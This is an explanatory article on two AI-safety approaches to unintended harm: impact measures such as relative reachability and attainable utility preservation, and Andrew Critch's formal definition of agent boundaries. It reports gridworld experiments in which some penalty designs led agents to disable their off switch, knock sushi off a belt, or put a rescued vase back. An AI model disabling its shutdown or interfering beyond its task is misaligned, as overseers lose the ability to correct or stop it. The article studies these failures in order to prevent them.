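# Boundary respect and impact measures: two ways to keep an AI from doing unintended harm

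## What problem do low-impact agents and boundary-respecting agents address?

Low-impact agents and boundary-respecting agents are two proposed designs for AI systems that do a task without causing unintended damage. An agent is a system, such as a program or robot, that observes its surroundings and chooses actions. Designers usually set its goal with a reward function, a formula that scores what the agent does, and the agent learns or computes the behaviour with the highest score. Anything the formula leaves out doesn't affect the score, so the agent has no reason to avoid damaging it. A low-impact agent loses points for changing the world more than its task requires. A boundary-respecting agent avoids interfering with the insides of other agents, such as people's bodies and minds, and with the decisions those agents make.

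### The vase and the omelette

The standard example comes from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), which describes a robot that earns reward for moving a box across a room with a vase of water in its path. The robot will probably knock the vase over. Its reward is the same whether or not the vase survives, and going around takes longer, so even a tiny gain in speed is enough to favor the direct path.

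*Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) adds a second case, in which an agent has to make an omelette. Breaking eggs is as irreversible as breaking the vase, but the agent can't make an omelette without breaking eggs, while the robot can reach the far side of the room without breaking the vase. Researchers call the broken vase a side effect, meaning a disruption of the environment that the agent's task did not require. A rule against irreversible changes would protect the vase but also forbid making omelettes, so a workable rule has to take the task into account.

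The vase is an example of reward misspecification, where the designers write down a reward that differs from what they want. *Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) describes reward design as a game with many rounds. The designers supply a reward function, the agent acts on it, and the designers see what went wrong and supply a better one. Most errors can be fixed this way. If a factory robot drives to the wrong place, its designers can correct the reward so that it drives somewhere else. But if it wrecks an expensive machine, no new reward function will get widgets out of that machine again. This is why irreversible side effects have had most of the attention.

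An agent can cause harmful side effects even when its objective is good. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (2020) describes a robot vacuum cleaner in Florida that ran over animal faeces and kept cleaning, smearing the mess around the house. The paper attributes such side effects to the agent's incomplete knowledge of its surroundings. A general rule against side effects only partly solves this problem, because an agent that cannot recognise the mess cannot count it as damage.

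### Why a list of forbidden effects fails

A designer could subtract points for breaking the vase, but Amodei and colleagues point out that the robot could cause many other kinds of harm, such as shorting out an electrical socket or damaging the walls. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a set of small test environments for learning agents, adds scratched furniture and collisions with people. Krakovna and colleagues grant that explicit penalties can be enough for an agent that works in a narrow range of settings, but they object that the method takes a great deal of human effort and is unlikely to keep up as environments become more varied.

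The list also has to grow with the agent's abilities, because each item rules out plans that somebody thought of, and a more capable agent can find others. Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, consider the goals "make paperclips", "filter spam in this account" and "cure this person's cancer". A weak AI will pursue these roughly as intended, since it has few other means. A very powerful one could filter spam by shutting down the entire internet, or get rid of the cancer by killing the patient and destroying all her cells. The designer adds "and don't kill anyone", but the AI then finds a plan that involves imprisoning people, so the designer adds a clause about that, and later others about happiness and free will.

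Researchers have therefore looked for one general rule. Amodei and colleagues give two reasons to expect that one exists. First, side effects are similar across tasks. A painting robot and a cleaning robot should both avoid knocking over furniture, so a safeguard developed for one might also work for the other. Second, a random disruption is more likely to hurt than to help, because people have already arranged their surroundings to suit themselves. This second reason is about averages, and it is weaker wherever existing conditions are bad.

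Krakovna, a research scientist at DeepMind, called this programme "minimalistic value alignment" in a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP. Human values are hard to specify in full, but a heuristic such as "low impact" might prevent a catastrophe by capturing enough of what people do not want. Krakovna doubted, however, that such a heuristic could work without drawing on human values at all. In an example Krakovna credited to Armstrong, an agent knocks a bucket of water into a swimming pool. The loss may be serious if the water was special, though nobody would care if it was ordinary, and the splash is not enough to tell which it was.

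### Two candidate rules

One approach is to design an agent that changes little in the world. Amodei and colleagues proposed an "impact regularizer", a term in the agent's objective that favours less disruptive ways of reaching the goal. They also saw that the simplest version, which penalises any difference between the present state of the world and its starting state, would make the agent resist every change, including changes that other people make. Armstrong and Levinstein instead compared the actual world with one in which the AI was never successfully turned on. They would describe both worlds by millions or even billions of variables, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange, so that a powerful AI could hardly do anything large without changing some of them. Later measures tracked what the agent is able to do. Krakovna and colleagues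 introduced relative reachability, which averages how much harder states of the world have become for the agent to reach. Turner and colleagues followed with attainable utility preservation, which penalises changes in the agent's ability to pursue a set of auxiliary goals. A review by Danilo Naiff and Shashwat Goel, *Low-impact agency* (2023), describes this line of work as concerned with the "do nothing else" part of an instruction. Research continues with *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026), which extends Turner's method to arbitrary scoring functions and tunes the strength of the penalty while the system runs, with a statistical guarantee on the long-run rate of undesirable outcomes.

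The other candidate is to leave other agents' insides and decisions alone. Andrew Critch developed this idea in a series of posts that began in July 2022. *«Boundaries», Part 3a* (Critch, October 2022) defines a boundary mathematically as, roughly, the part of a living system through which nearly all influence between inside and outside passes. Critch's examples include cell membranes, human skin, garden fences and national borders. Crossing a boundary is not always a violation. Two paramecia may open up to each other and exchange DNA, and if each does so by its own way of deciding, neither has violated the other. The researcher known as davidad soon put the idea at the centre of a plan for safe AI called the Open Agency Architecture. Chris Lakin reports in *boundaries for formalizing an mvp morality* (2023) that davidad hoped the first very powerful systems would need only the minimum of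 ethics that keeps people safe, rather than an understanding of all human ethics. A ban on violating boundaries might supply most of that minimum. But in their exchange *What does davidad want from «boundaries»?* (2024), davidad agreed with Lakin that clean air and clean water would probably need separate specifications.

The two lines of work have always overlapped somewhat. Critch listed impact regularisation among eight problems that a better notion of boundaries should help to solve. In a plan from August 2022, which Lakin excerpts in *«Boundaries/Membranes» and AI safety compilation* (2023), Critch made the stronger claim that many attempts at "minimizing side effects" can "often be more specifically operationalized as respecting boundaries". If that is right, much of the research on impact measures has been an indirect way of working on boundaries.

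### Terms and tools

Most work on impact measures models the agent's situation as a Markov decision process, a step-by-step model in which what happens next depends only on the present state and the agent's action. Its parts are easy to point to in the room with the vase:

- A state is a complete description of the environment at one moment, such as "robot at A, vase whole".
- An action is what the agent does in one time step, such as moving one square to the left.
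- A policy is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each state, such as "head straight for B".
- The reward is the number the agent receives for an action in a state, such as 1 point for arriving at B and 0 otherwise.
- The discount factor, a number between 0 and 1, shrinks later rewards. With a factor of 0.99, a point that arrives ten steps from now is worth 0.99¹⁰, or about 0.90.
- The no-op is the action of doing nothing for one time step, as when the robot stands still.

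The no-op matters because impact measures often compare what the agent did with what would have happened had it done nothing. Doing nothing is well defined in a simulated grid, but Amodei and colleagues warn that it may not be passive in the physical world, for instance if a robot suddenly stops while carrying a heavy box.

Enough reward can outweigh a penalty, while a constraint rules an action out whatever the reward. Suppose the path through the vase takes 10 steps and the detour takes 14. With 1 point for arrival and a discount factor of 0.99, the short path is worth about 0.904 and the detour about 0.869, so the robot breaks the vase to gain less than 0.04 points. A single penalty of 0.05 for breaking the vase is enough to make it take the detour. With the same penalty per egg, breaking three eggs loses the robot at most 0.15 points, so it still makes an omelette worth 1 point. A constraint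 against irreversible breakage would protect the vase too, but it would also rule out the omelette. Krakovna and colleagues prefer a penalty for this reason. They argue that constraints work well when designers know exactly what the agent must avoid, but are too inflexible as a general criterion.

The drawback of this flexibility is that a larger reward can outweigh the penalty. If the reward for arrival rises from 1 point to 2, the short path gains about 0.07 over the detour. That exceeds the penalty of 0.05, so the agent breaks the vase again. Armstrong and Levinstein guard against this by capping the reward for the task but not the penalty, so that no achievement can outweigh unlimited disruption.

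The work on boundaries relies heavily on two further tools from probability theory. One is mutual information, which measures, in bits, how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. A fair coin and a lamp that lights up only on heads share one bit, because seeing the lamp tells you how the coin fell. Two unconnected coins share none. Mutual information does not measure how much anything matters. Amodei and colleagues describe an agent that can choose whether to press a button that cuts the power to a million houses. Its choice carries at most one bit, though the effect is enormous. Conversely, if somebody in the room writes down everything an agent does, the agent's actions share a great deal of information with the world but may change almost nothing. The button example was aimed at empowerment, a measure of how much an agent's choices can influence the future, but the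 same concern applies to measuring harm in bits, and Critch's definition measures leaks through a boundary in bits.

A Markov blanket is a set of variables that separates an inside from an outside, so that once the blanket's state is known, the outside gives no further information about the inside. In *Formalizing «Boundaries» with Markov blankets* (2023), Lakin uses the example of a light shining into someone's eyes, which then send signals to the brain. Someone who already knew exactly what the eyes were doing would learn nothing more about the brain by inspecting the lamp. Actual blankets don't separate perfectly. A virus in the air can affect a person in ways that the person neither notices nor controls, so Critch requires only approximate separation.

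Breaking the vase removes every future in which it is whole, and an impact measure can register that loss. But a vase makes no decisions and has no inside to protect, so a boundary rule covers it only if breaking it crosses someone else's boundary, perhaps that of the household that owns it. This may be a gap in the boundary rule, or it may show that the harm is to the owner rather than the vase. Four broader questions follow. How do the two rules differ when written as formulas? Does one contain the other, as Critch's remark about side effects suggests? Which harms does each fail to prevent? Can a single agent follow both?

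## How does an impact measure score what an agent does?

An impact measure compares the actual state of the world with some other state and turns the difference into a number. Krakovna and colleagues split this into two choices that a designer can make separately. The baseline is the state to compare with, and the deviation measure is the rule that produces the number. At every time step the agent receives

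task reward − β · d(s; b)

where s is the actual state, b is the baseline state, d is the deviation measure and β sets how heavily the penalty counts. Either choice can go wrong. A bad baseline can give the agent a reason to meddle with events that are none of its business, and a bad deviation measure can leave it indifferent between breaking one vase and breaking a hundred.

### Choosing the baseline

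The simplest baseline is the starting state. It works in a room where only the robot moves anything. Elsewhere, it gives the agent a reason to resist changes it didn't cause, as Amodei and colleagues recognized. Turner and colleagues give the example of an agent that has a reason to stop the hands of a clock from moving.

Krakovna and colleagues built a small simulated restaurant to show this. A conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi towards a hungry customer, who eats it when it reaches the end. The agent earns its reward at a goal square, and the trip takes the same number of steps whether or not it knocks the dish off the belt on the way. Once the customer has eaten, the agent can no longer reach any state with the dish in it, and a penalty based on the starting state counts this as a loss. To avoid the penalty, the agent knocks the dish off the belt before the customer can eat it.

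Researchers call this fault interference. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, later gave an exact test for it. They set the task reward to zero everywhere, so that only the term for side effects remains. If any policy then scores better than the default policy, such as always doing nothing, the agent has an incentive to interfere.

The inaction baseline removes this incentive in the restaurant. It is the state that would exist now if the agent had done nothing since the start. The customer eats the sushi in that world too, so the measure adds no penalty when the customer eats it. Armstrong and Levinstein use a version of this baseline, a world where nobody ever turned the AI on.

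But the inaction baseline causes its own problem, called offsetting. Suppose a vase on a conveyor belt will break when it reaches the end, and the agent earns a reward for lifting it off. The vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing, so the rescue makes the world differ from the baseline, and the measure penalizes the agent for that difference at every step. The agent can end the penalty by putting the vase back on the belt, which it does as soon as it has collected the reward.

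Turner and colleagues introduced the stepwise inaction baseline to prevent this. It is the state that would exist if the agent had skipped only its last action. The agent is penalized only once for lifting the vase, when it does so. After that, the baseline includes the rescued vase, so returning it to the belt would count as a new change.

They also point out that each baseline fits a different assumption about where the good features of a situation come from. The starting-state baseline makes sense if people have already arranged things as they want them. The inaction baseline makes sense if processes already under way will lead to good results. The stepwise baseline allows for people who keep rearranging things in response to what the agent does.

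### Effects that arrive late

The plain stepwise baseline misses delayed effects. If an agent drops a vase from a high-rise building, the vase is still whole one step later. When it hits the ground, it would have broken whatever the agent did in the last step, so the baseline already includes the broken vase.

The remedy is an inaction rollout, a prediction of what follows from a given state if the agent does nothing from then on. The designer runs one rollout from the state just after the drop, in which the vase breaks, and another from the state that a no-op would have produced, in which it stays whole. The penalty compares these two futures instead of the two present states. Turner and colleagues compare them at a single later time step, which is easy to compute but leaves out anything that happens afterwards. Krakovna and colleagues compare them at all later steps, giving the step k steps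 ahead a weight of (1 − γ)γᵏ, where γ is the discount factor, so that distant effects count for less.

Even with rollouts, the stepwise baseline can give an agent no reason to prevent harm it has set in motion. The 2020 paper by Krakovna and colleagues illustrates this with an agent that must open the front door to go to the shop. If the door stays open, the wind will knock over a vase inside. The agent is penalized when it opens the door, because the rollout from that moment includes a broken vase, and it gets this penalty whether or not it shuts the door behind it. Once it is outside, the vase will break by default, so the stepwise baseline gives it no reason to go back and shut the door. The inaction baseline does, because it compares the outcome with one where the agent never left home and the vase is whole. The paper therefore recommends the inaction baseline, reversing the group's earlier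 preference for the stepwise one.

That brings back offsetting, in which the agent undoes an effect of its own earlier action. In *Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures*, Krakovna (posting on LessWrong as Vika, 2020) observes that shutting the door is also offsetting. Offsetting is harmful only when the effect it undoes was the point of the task. One proposed fix is to give the task reward only while the task stays done, so that an agent that puts the vase back on the belt stops receiving reward. Another is to restart the inaction baseline from the current state each time the agent collects a reward.

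Both kinds of inaction baseline also depend on what "doing nothing" means. If an agent driving a car on a winding road does nothing, the car crashes. Krakovna and colleagues note that the stepwise baseline would therefore not penalize the agent for spilling coffee in the car, because the crash would have spilled it anyway. "Follow the road" would be a better default, but such a default is hard to define without knowing the task.

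Fixing such cases by choosing a baseline in which things go well would change the baseline's purpose. In the discussion under the post, Vika explains that the baseline stands for what happens by default rather than what should happen, and that it is meant to filter out effects the agent did not cause. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) likewise describes the baseline in this literature as a reference point for measuring impact, not a standard for judging performance. The agent therefore receives no penalty for merely letting a bad default outcome happen.

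### Choosing the deviation measure

Early work on reversible behaviour asked whether the agent could get back to where it started. To turn this into a number, Krakovna and colleagues define the reachability of a state y from a state x as

R(x; y) = the largest expected value of γᴺ that any policy achieves

where N is the number of steps the policy takes to get from x to y. With γ below 1, nearer states have a higher reachability. With γ = 1, reachability is simply the highest probability of ever arriving. The unreachability measure is then

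UR(s; b) = 1 − R(s; b)

which is 0 if the agent is already in the baseline state and 1 if it can never get there.

Any irreversible act raises unreachability to its maximum of 1, so an agent that has broken one vase can break ninety-nine more without adding to its penalty. The same problem appears in a test environment where a box blocks the agent's way. The agent can push the box down into a corner, where nobody can retrieve it, or take a slightly longer path and push it to the right. After pushing it right, the agent can still move the box back, but it ends up on the other side of the box, so it can't restore the exact starting state. Both pushes score 1, so the agent takes the shorter path.

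Relative reachability looks at all states instead of one:

RR(s; b) = (1/n) · Σₓ max(R(b; x) − R(s; x), 0)

Here n is the number of states, and x runs through all of them. For each x, the formula measures how much harder x is to reach from the actual state than from the baseline, counting zero if it is no harder, and then averages the results.

Krakovna and colleagues work through a world with only two vases and four possible states: both whole, only the first broken, only the second broken, and both broken. When both vases are whole, the agent can reach all four states. After breaking the first vase, it can reach only the current state and the one with both broken. With γ = 1, the score is 0.5 because the agent has lost access to two of the four states. Breaking both vases loses three of the four and scores 0.75. The unreachability measure would give a score of 1 in either case.

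Comparing reachability state by state can reveal losses that a before-and-after comparison of a single total, such as the agent's empowerment, would miss, because gains can offset losses in the total. If the agent smashed a vase and gained access to something else of equal variety, its empowerment might not change, but relative reachability would still count the states with the whole vase as lost.

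The measure treats all states as equally important, but people do not. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving each state a weight and learning the weights from human feedback. They also note that the measure accounts for the time it takes to reach a state but no other downside of getting there, so a state one step away counts as close even if that step is disastrous.

Attainable utility preservation replaces states with goals. The designer supplies a set of auxiliary reward functions, and the agent learns how well it could do on each. Write Qᵢ(s, a) for the most discounted reward the agent could collect under auxiliary goal i if it took action a in state s and then acted as well as possible. Turner and colleagues define

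Penalty(s, a) = Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, no-op)|

Scale(s) = Σᵢ Qᵢ(s, no-op)

AUP reward(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ · Penalty(s, a) / Scale(s)

where R is the task reward. The stepwise baseline is built in, since every comparison is with a no-op at the same moment. Dividing by the scale is necessary because the units of a reward function are arbitrary. Multiplying every auxiliary reward by ten would multiply the penalty by ten but leave the ratio unchanged. The parameter λ plays the part of β, and Turner and colleagues loosely interpret it as the designer's belief about how badly the task reward might be misspecified.

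The auxiliary goals don't have to include the designers' real goal. The method relies on a link between an agent's ability to achieve one goal and its ability to achieve others. Spilling paint on a factory floor interferes with every goal that needs a clean floor, and the designers' real goal is probably one of them.

### A worked example

For the robot with the vase in its path, each route counts as a single action. The robot's two auxiliary goals are to put flowers in the vase and to reach a shelf beside the short path.

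| | Flowers in the vase | Reaching the shelf | Task reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| No-op | 10 | 8 | 0 |
| Through the vase | 0 | 9 | 1 |
| Detour | 10 | 7.5 | 0.95 |

The scale is 10 + 8 = 18. Going through the vase changes the first value by 10 and the second by 1, so the penalty is 11. The detour changes only the second value, by 0.5. With λ = 0.5 the scores are

Through the vase: 1 − 0.5 · 11/18 = 0.694

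Detour: 0.95 − 0.5 · 0.5/18 = 0.936

Doing nothing scores 0, so the robot takes the detour. It would do so for any λ between about 0.086 and 34.2. With a smaller λ it would break the vase, and with a larger one it would do nothing.

The result depends on the auxiliary goals. If the shelf were the only one, the scale would be 8, and the robot would break the vase because the path through it would score 0.938 and the detour only 0.919. At least one goal has to be sensitive to the damage, though nobody has to know in advance which one.

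### The form they share

Krakovna and colleagues show that relative reachability and attainable utility belong to one family:

d(s; b) = Σₓ wₓ · f(Vₓ(b) − Vₓ(s))

Here x ranges over sources of value, Vₓ(b) and Vₓ(s) are the values of the baseline and actual states according to x, wₓ is the weight given to x, and f turns each difference between those two values into a contribution to the penalty. In relative reachability, each x is a state, and Vₓ is how easily the agent can reach it. In attainable utility, each x is a reward function, and Vₓ is the most reward the agent can get under it.

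Relative reachability is a special case of attainable utility. Suppose there is one auxiliary goal for each state, worth 1 point on arrival and 0 otherwise, and the agent can collect the point only once per episode. For a state N steps away, the most the agent can expect to earn is γᴺ, which is that state's reachability. If f also counts only decreases, the two measures are the same.

The original versions differ in f. Relative reachability uses f(d) = max(d, 0), which penalizes the agent only when something gets harder. Attainable utility uses f(d) = |d|, which penalizes any change. The choice makes little difference in the worked example, where counting only decreases would change the score of the path through the vase from 0.694 to 0.722.

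Whether a measure counts only decreases or any change matters a great deal when people try to switch the agent off. A switched-off agent can achieve almost nothing, so if doing nothing leads to shutdown, the baseline values are close to zero. Disabling the off switch raises nearly all of them, which is penalised heavily if the measure counts any change but not at all if it counts only decreases. Turner and colleagues therefore penalise increases too, although they grant that it looks odd to penalise an agent for becoming better able to do what its designers want. Krakovna and colleagues observe that the agent is then also penalised for improvements and may be slower to make changes that people would welcome.

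### The gridworld experiments

Both groups tested their measures in gridworlds, simulated rooms of a few dozen squares at most. Each environment tests for one bad incentive.

Krakovna and colleagues combined the three baselines with unreachability, relative reachability and attainable utility, in discounted and undiscounted versions and with both choices of f. (They left out undiscounted attainable utility, which did not converge.) Their agent used tabular Q-learning, a method that stores a separate value for every state and action and updates it from experience. It trained for 9,000 episodes with less and less random exploration, followed by 1,000 with none. They averaged the results over 20 random seeds and used a hidden performance score on which 1 meant the desired behaviour and 0 the bad one. These combinations failed:

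| Environment | Bad behaviour | Penalties that produced it |
|---|---|---|
| Sushi | Takes the dish off the belt | Relative reachability and attainable utility with the starting-state baseline |
| Vase | Puts the rescued vase back | With the inaction baseline: discounted unreachability, discounted relative reachability, and relative reachability or attainable utility when f counts any change |
| Box | Pushes the box into the corner | Unreachability with every baseline |
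| Survival | Disables the off switch | With the inaction baseline: relative reachability and attainable utility when f counts decreases only |

Unreachability passed the sushi test with the starting-state baseline only because its penalty had no influence. The agent could not return to the starting state whatever it did, so the penalty was always at its maximum. Undiscounted relative reachability avoided offsetting under the inaction baseline when it counted only decreases, because lifting the vase off the belt is reversible and so incurred no penalty. Across the sushi, vase and box environments, the best combinations were relative reachability or attainable utility with the stepwise baseline, and undiscounted relative reachability with the inaction baseline. The off-switch test did not include the stepwise baseline, because the method for computing rollouts assumed a deterministic environment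 and this one was not deterministic.

An agent with no penalty scored 0.8 in the sushi environment and 0.98 in the vase environment. The poorly designed penalties reduced these scores to 0, so in those two cases the penalties themselves caused the harm. The successes also came under favorable conditions. The experimenters had a perfect simulator to work out what a no-op would do, and they tuned β separately for each penalty and environment by picking the value with the best average performance. A designer who could already measure true performance would have much less need of an impact measure.

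Turner and colleagues used five environments with similar tests:

- In Options, the agent should not push a crate into a corner.
- In Damage, it should not bump into a person who is pacing up and down.
- In Correction, it should not disable an off switch.
- In Offset, it should not put a rescued vase back on the belt.
- In Interference, it should not stop a pallet that is on its way to a person.

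By default, Turner and colleagues gave the agent 30 auxiliary reward functions, each of which assigned a random number between 0 and 1 to every state. The full method, which planned nine steps ahead with a perfect model and used inaction rollouts, passed all five tests. The variants failed where the theory predicts. The agent stopped the pallet with the starting-state baseline, put the vase back with the inaction baseline, and disabled the off switch when the penalty counted only decreases. The original form of relative reachability, which used an inaction baseline and counted only decreases, failed both Offset and Correction. Turner and colleagues expected it to pass every test if it used the stepwise baseline and counted any change, so the experiment is evidence for those two design choices more than for goals over states.

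The version of AUP that learned without a model and compared only single steps also failed Correction. Turner and colleagues explain why with a simple auxiliary goal that gives 1 point for every step the agent stays on. With γ = 0.996, disabling the switch now is worth 1/(1 − γ) = 250 points, and waiting one step before disabling it is worth 249. The one-step difference is therefore only 1, although an agent that never disables the switch will be shut off. Using a rollout fixes this, because the agent is then assumed to keep doing nothing until the shutdown happens. In this environment the agent can't reach its goal without disabling the switch, so an agent that passes the test doesn't complete its task.

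Five random auxiliary goals were enough. The experimenters argue that if the ability to pursue one goal were unrelated to the ability to pursue another, they would have needed an enormous number of goals to find one resembling "don't have side effects". The small worlds probably helped. Each random goal assigned a value to every state, so losing a large share of the states was likely to reduce what the agent could get under almost any goal.

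### SafeLife

Neither method could run unchanged in a much larger world. Exact relative reachability needs a value for every pair of states, so a world with a million states needs a trillion values. AUP needs only one value function per auxiliary goal, but learning that function for a random goal over billions of states is extremely hard.

*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) tested AUP in SafeLife, a test suite introduced in *SafeLife 1.0* (2019). SafeLife builds on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die depending on how many living neighbours they have. Small disturbances can spread in ways that are hard to foresee. In the "append" tasks, the agent earns reward for creating grey cells in marked areas, and in the "prune" task, it earns reward for removing red cells. The grid also contains scattered patterns of green cells,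 which don't affect the task reward. The side-effect score measures how much the positions of the green cells at the end of an episode differ from what they would have been without the agent.

The experimenters used a single auxiliary goal, which they did not choose by hand. They first had the agent move at random for 100,000 steps and collected what it saw. They then trained a neural network to compress each observation into one number, which served as the auxiliary reward. The agent spent a million steps learning to pursue this reward, then 3.9 million steps on the actual task with the AUP penalty, whose weight λ rose from 0.001 to 0.1. They compared this agent with one trained on the task reward alone using PPO, a standard learning algorithm.

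| Task | Side effects compared with PPO | Task reward compared with PPO |
|---|---|---|
| append-still-easy | 27.8% | higher |
| prune-still-easy | about 75% | about the same |
| append-still (more green cells) | 63% | lower |
| append-spawn (new cells appear at random) | 39% | 111% |

Side effects fell by different amounts depending on the randomly generated levels. In a separate series of runs on append-still-easy, the same default settings removed slightly less than half of PPO's side effects. The main comparison tested agents on the same levels they had trained on.

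A cruder penalty counted how many cells differed from the start of the episode, so it combined a starting-state baseline with a simple deviation measure. An agent with this penalty caused fewer side effects than one with AUP on prune-still-easy and append-still, where little changes unless the agent acts, but it earned less task reward. On append-spawn, where new cells keep appearing, it wandered erratically and usually earned nothing.

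AUP earned more partly because it gives only a small penalty for changes that the agent can easily undo. Turner and colleagues prove that if the agent can get from either of two states to the other in at most k steps, its value under any reward function between 0 and 1 differs between them by at most (1 − γᵏ)/(1 − γ). With the SafeLife setting of γ = 0.97, this limit is 1.97 for states two steps apart, compared with about 33 for states any distance apart. An AUP agent can therefore push a crate aside and put it back with little penalty.

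Some of the results puzzled the experimenters. In the gridworlds, more auxiliary goals had meant fewer side effects, but in SafeLife one goal worked well and four or eight worked worse. Raising λ made the agent more cautious until it stopped moving. The experimenters also warned that an agent may have effects too far away to change its own auxiliary values, which is one of several kinds of harm that these measures miss.

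### Work since 2020

The paper that introduced the door example also derived relative reachability in a different way. Krakovna and colleagues started from the idea that side effects matter because people may want the agent to do something else afterwards. They gave the agent a bonus for being able to complete a future task, which is to reach a randomly chosen state. On its own, this bonus causes interference, since the agent would save the sushi in case a later task needs it.

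To prevent this, the paper adds a hypothetical second agent that starts from the baseline state with the same goal. The actual agent receives the bonus only once both agents have reached the goal. In a deterministic world, the bonus for each future task is then the smaller of two reachabilities, one from the actual state and one from the baseline. The relative reachability penalty is the baseline reachability minus this bonus. The agent can't change the baseline reachability, so the bonus and the penalty create the same incentives. The paper proves that they create no incentive to interfere in deterministic worlds and leaves random worlds to future work.

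In gridworld tests, the exact version of the bonus, used with the baseline, caused no interference or side effects, but it ran out of memory on a puzzle with three boxes and three coins. An approximation using a small neural network could handle that puzzle, but it caused about one side effect per episode, compared with three for an agent with no bonus. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) remarks that this method and AUP both protect the agent's own options, which may differ from those of the people around it.

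Turner's doctoral thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), recast the problem as a game between a person and an AI that does not know the goal until the person reveals it. Until then, the best the AI can do is act so that it will do well on average across the goals the person might have. This gives a reason for keeping options open, and it implies that choosing auxiliary goals means judging which goals are plausible.

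More recent work uses parts of these measures for other purposes. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) connects side-effect penalties to the problem of AI agents that call software tools without knowing what the calls will change. It also cites a method that uses the order in which observations usually occur to learn which actions are reversible, without listing any states. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* applies AUP's penalty to the oversight of AI agents.

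*Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a formula with nearly the same form, in which an action's utility is its outcome minus β times its harm rate relative to a reference action. As with the baseline above, the designer can fix the reference action in advance or take it from a baseline policy. In the paper's medical example, surgery may leave some early-stage patients worse off than a less invasive treatment would have. The penalty depends on harm to the patient, whereas relative reachability and AUP would count that harm only if it changed what the agent itself could do.

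## How can respect for an agent's boundary be defined and measured?

Impact measures score what the acting agent can still do. A boundaries target concerns somebody else, so it needs a way to pick out which part of the world that somebody is, and a way to tell when an outside influence has bypassed their senses and choices. Critch offers both in *«Boundaries», Part 3a*, where a living system has to meet four conditions:

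- It is a part of the world.
- It has a boundary that approximately separates its inside, which Critch calls the viscera, from everything else.
- The boundary has passive features, which carry influence inwards, and active features, which carry it outwards.
- The boundary and the viscera together make decisions that keep all four conditions true.

A rock also has a surface and an inside, but it fails the last condition because it makes no decisions that keep it a rock.

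### Dividing the world into four parts

Critch models the world as a Markov chain, a sequence of states in which each state depends only on the one before. The state at time t describes every detail of the world, and a transition function gives the probability of every possible next state. Every agent is part of the state, so, unlike a Markov decision process, the chain has no separate input for an agent's actions.

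Each state then splits into four parts. For a person, they might be:

- V, the viscera: the brain and other organs.
- P, the passive boundary, which Critch also calls perception: the state of the eyes, ears and skin.
- A, the active boundary, or action: the state of the hands and voice.
- E, the environment: everything else, including any AI.

The parts must cover everything that matters without counting anything twice, but they need not be separate regions of space.

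From one time step to the next, each part influences itself and some of the others. Four direct influences should be missing: E to V, E to A, V to E and V to P. The environment should affect the person only through perception, and the person should affect the environment only through action. If a stranger asks you to raise your arm, the request passes through your ears and brain before the arm moves. If the stranger grabs your arm and lifts it, the environment has acted directly on A.

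Scott Garrabrant, whose own theory of agents is close to Critch's, praised the definition in the comments but doubted the clean split between A and P, since both sides, or neither, may seem to control some parts of a boundary. Critch proposed cutting the boundary into many small features and using the Shapley value, a game theory formula for dividing credit among contributors, to calculate how much V and E control each one. Garrabrant still found the split too approximate. The definition also simplifies time by using a single global clock. In *What does davidad want from «boundaries»?*, davidad calls this clock "clearly inadequate" and prefers an ordering that records only which events can cause which.

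### Measuring leaks in bits

Since the separation is only approximate, Critch measures the leaks with conditional mutual information. I(X; Y | Z) is the number of bits that Y reveals about X to someone who already knows Z. The two measures are

Infiltration = Agg over t of I(Vₜ₊₁, Aₜ₊₁ ; Eₜ | Vₜ, Aₜ, Pₜ)

Exfiltration = Agg over t of I(Eₜ₊₁, Pₜ₊₁ ; Vₜ | Eₜ, Aₜ, Pₜ)

Agg is any rule for combining the time steps into one number, such as the average, a discounted average or the maximum.

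Infiltration is how much knowing the state of the rest of the world would improve your prediction of what a person will do next, if you already knew the complete state of their body and brain. If the outside world affects the person only through their senses, your prediction would not improve, because you already know what their senses have registered.

Suppose a machine tosses a fair coin at every step. In one version, it announces the result, and a person who has agreed to take part raises an arm for heads. The coin affects the arm only through what the person hears, so infiltration is zero. In another version, the machine lifts the person's arm for heads and holds it down for tails. The coin completely determines the arm's next movement, and nothing in the person's own state predicts it, so infiltration is 1 bit per step. An observer who watched only the arm could not tell the two versions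 apart.

Exfiltration is the information that leaves the viscera, the agent's interior, without passing through an action. If a scanner reads which of four equally likely options a person has chosen before the person speaks or moves, the exfiltration is 2 bits. When infiltration and exfiltration are both zero, the boundary separates inside from outside perfectly.

### The decision rule

The fourth condition requires the system to make decisions. Critch represents these with a decision rule, a function that takes the present V, A and P, but not the environment, and gives probabilities for the next V and A. Any such rule will probably be a little wrong about a real organism because it leaves out the leaks.

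Critch calls the size of this mistake the description error. One way to measure it is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average number of extra bits of surprise from predicting the system with the rule instead of the true probabilities. The rule can't use E, even if the true probabilities depend on it. If a rule still matches the true probabilities perfectly at every step, the environment made no difference beyond what V, A and P already contained, so there was zero infiltration.

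With the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard identity makes the relation exact at each step:

description error = infiltration + misfit

The misfit is the divergence between the given rule and the best rule that ignores the environment. Neither term can be negative, so infiltration is the smallest error any decision rule could achieve. If infiltration is zero, some rule fits perfectly, though it may not be a rule anyone had in mind.

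A decision rule only has to describe what the system does, which may be far from optimal. The neuroscientist Karl Friston's theory of active inference divides organisms from their surroundings in nearly the same way as Critch does, but assumes that they minimize surprise. Critch objects that many organisms settle for what is good enough.

The rule must also keep fitting over time. For Critch, it does so only if infiltration stays low and the system's own choices don't destroy the rule's later accuracy. For example, a decision rule that leads a person off a cliff stops being accurate once the person dies. The definition is deliberately circular, since it treats survival as remaining the kind of decision-maker it describes.

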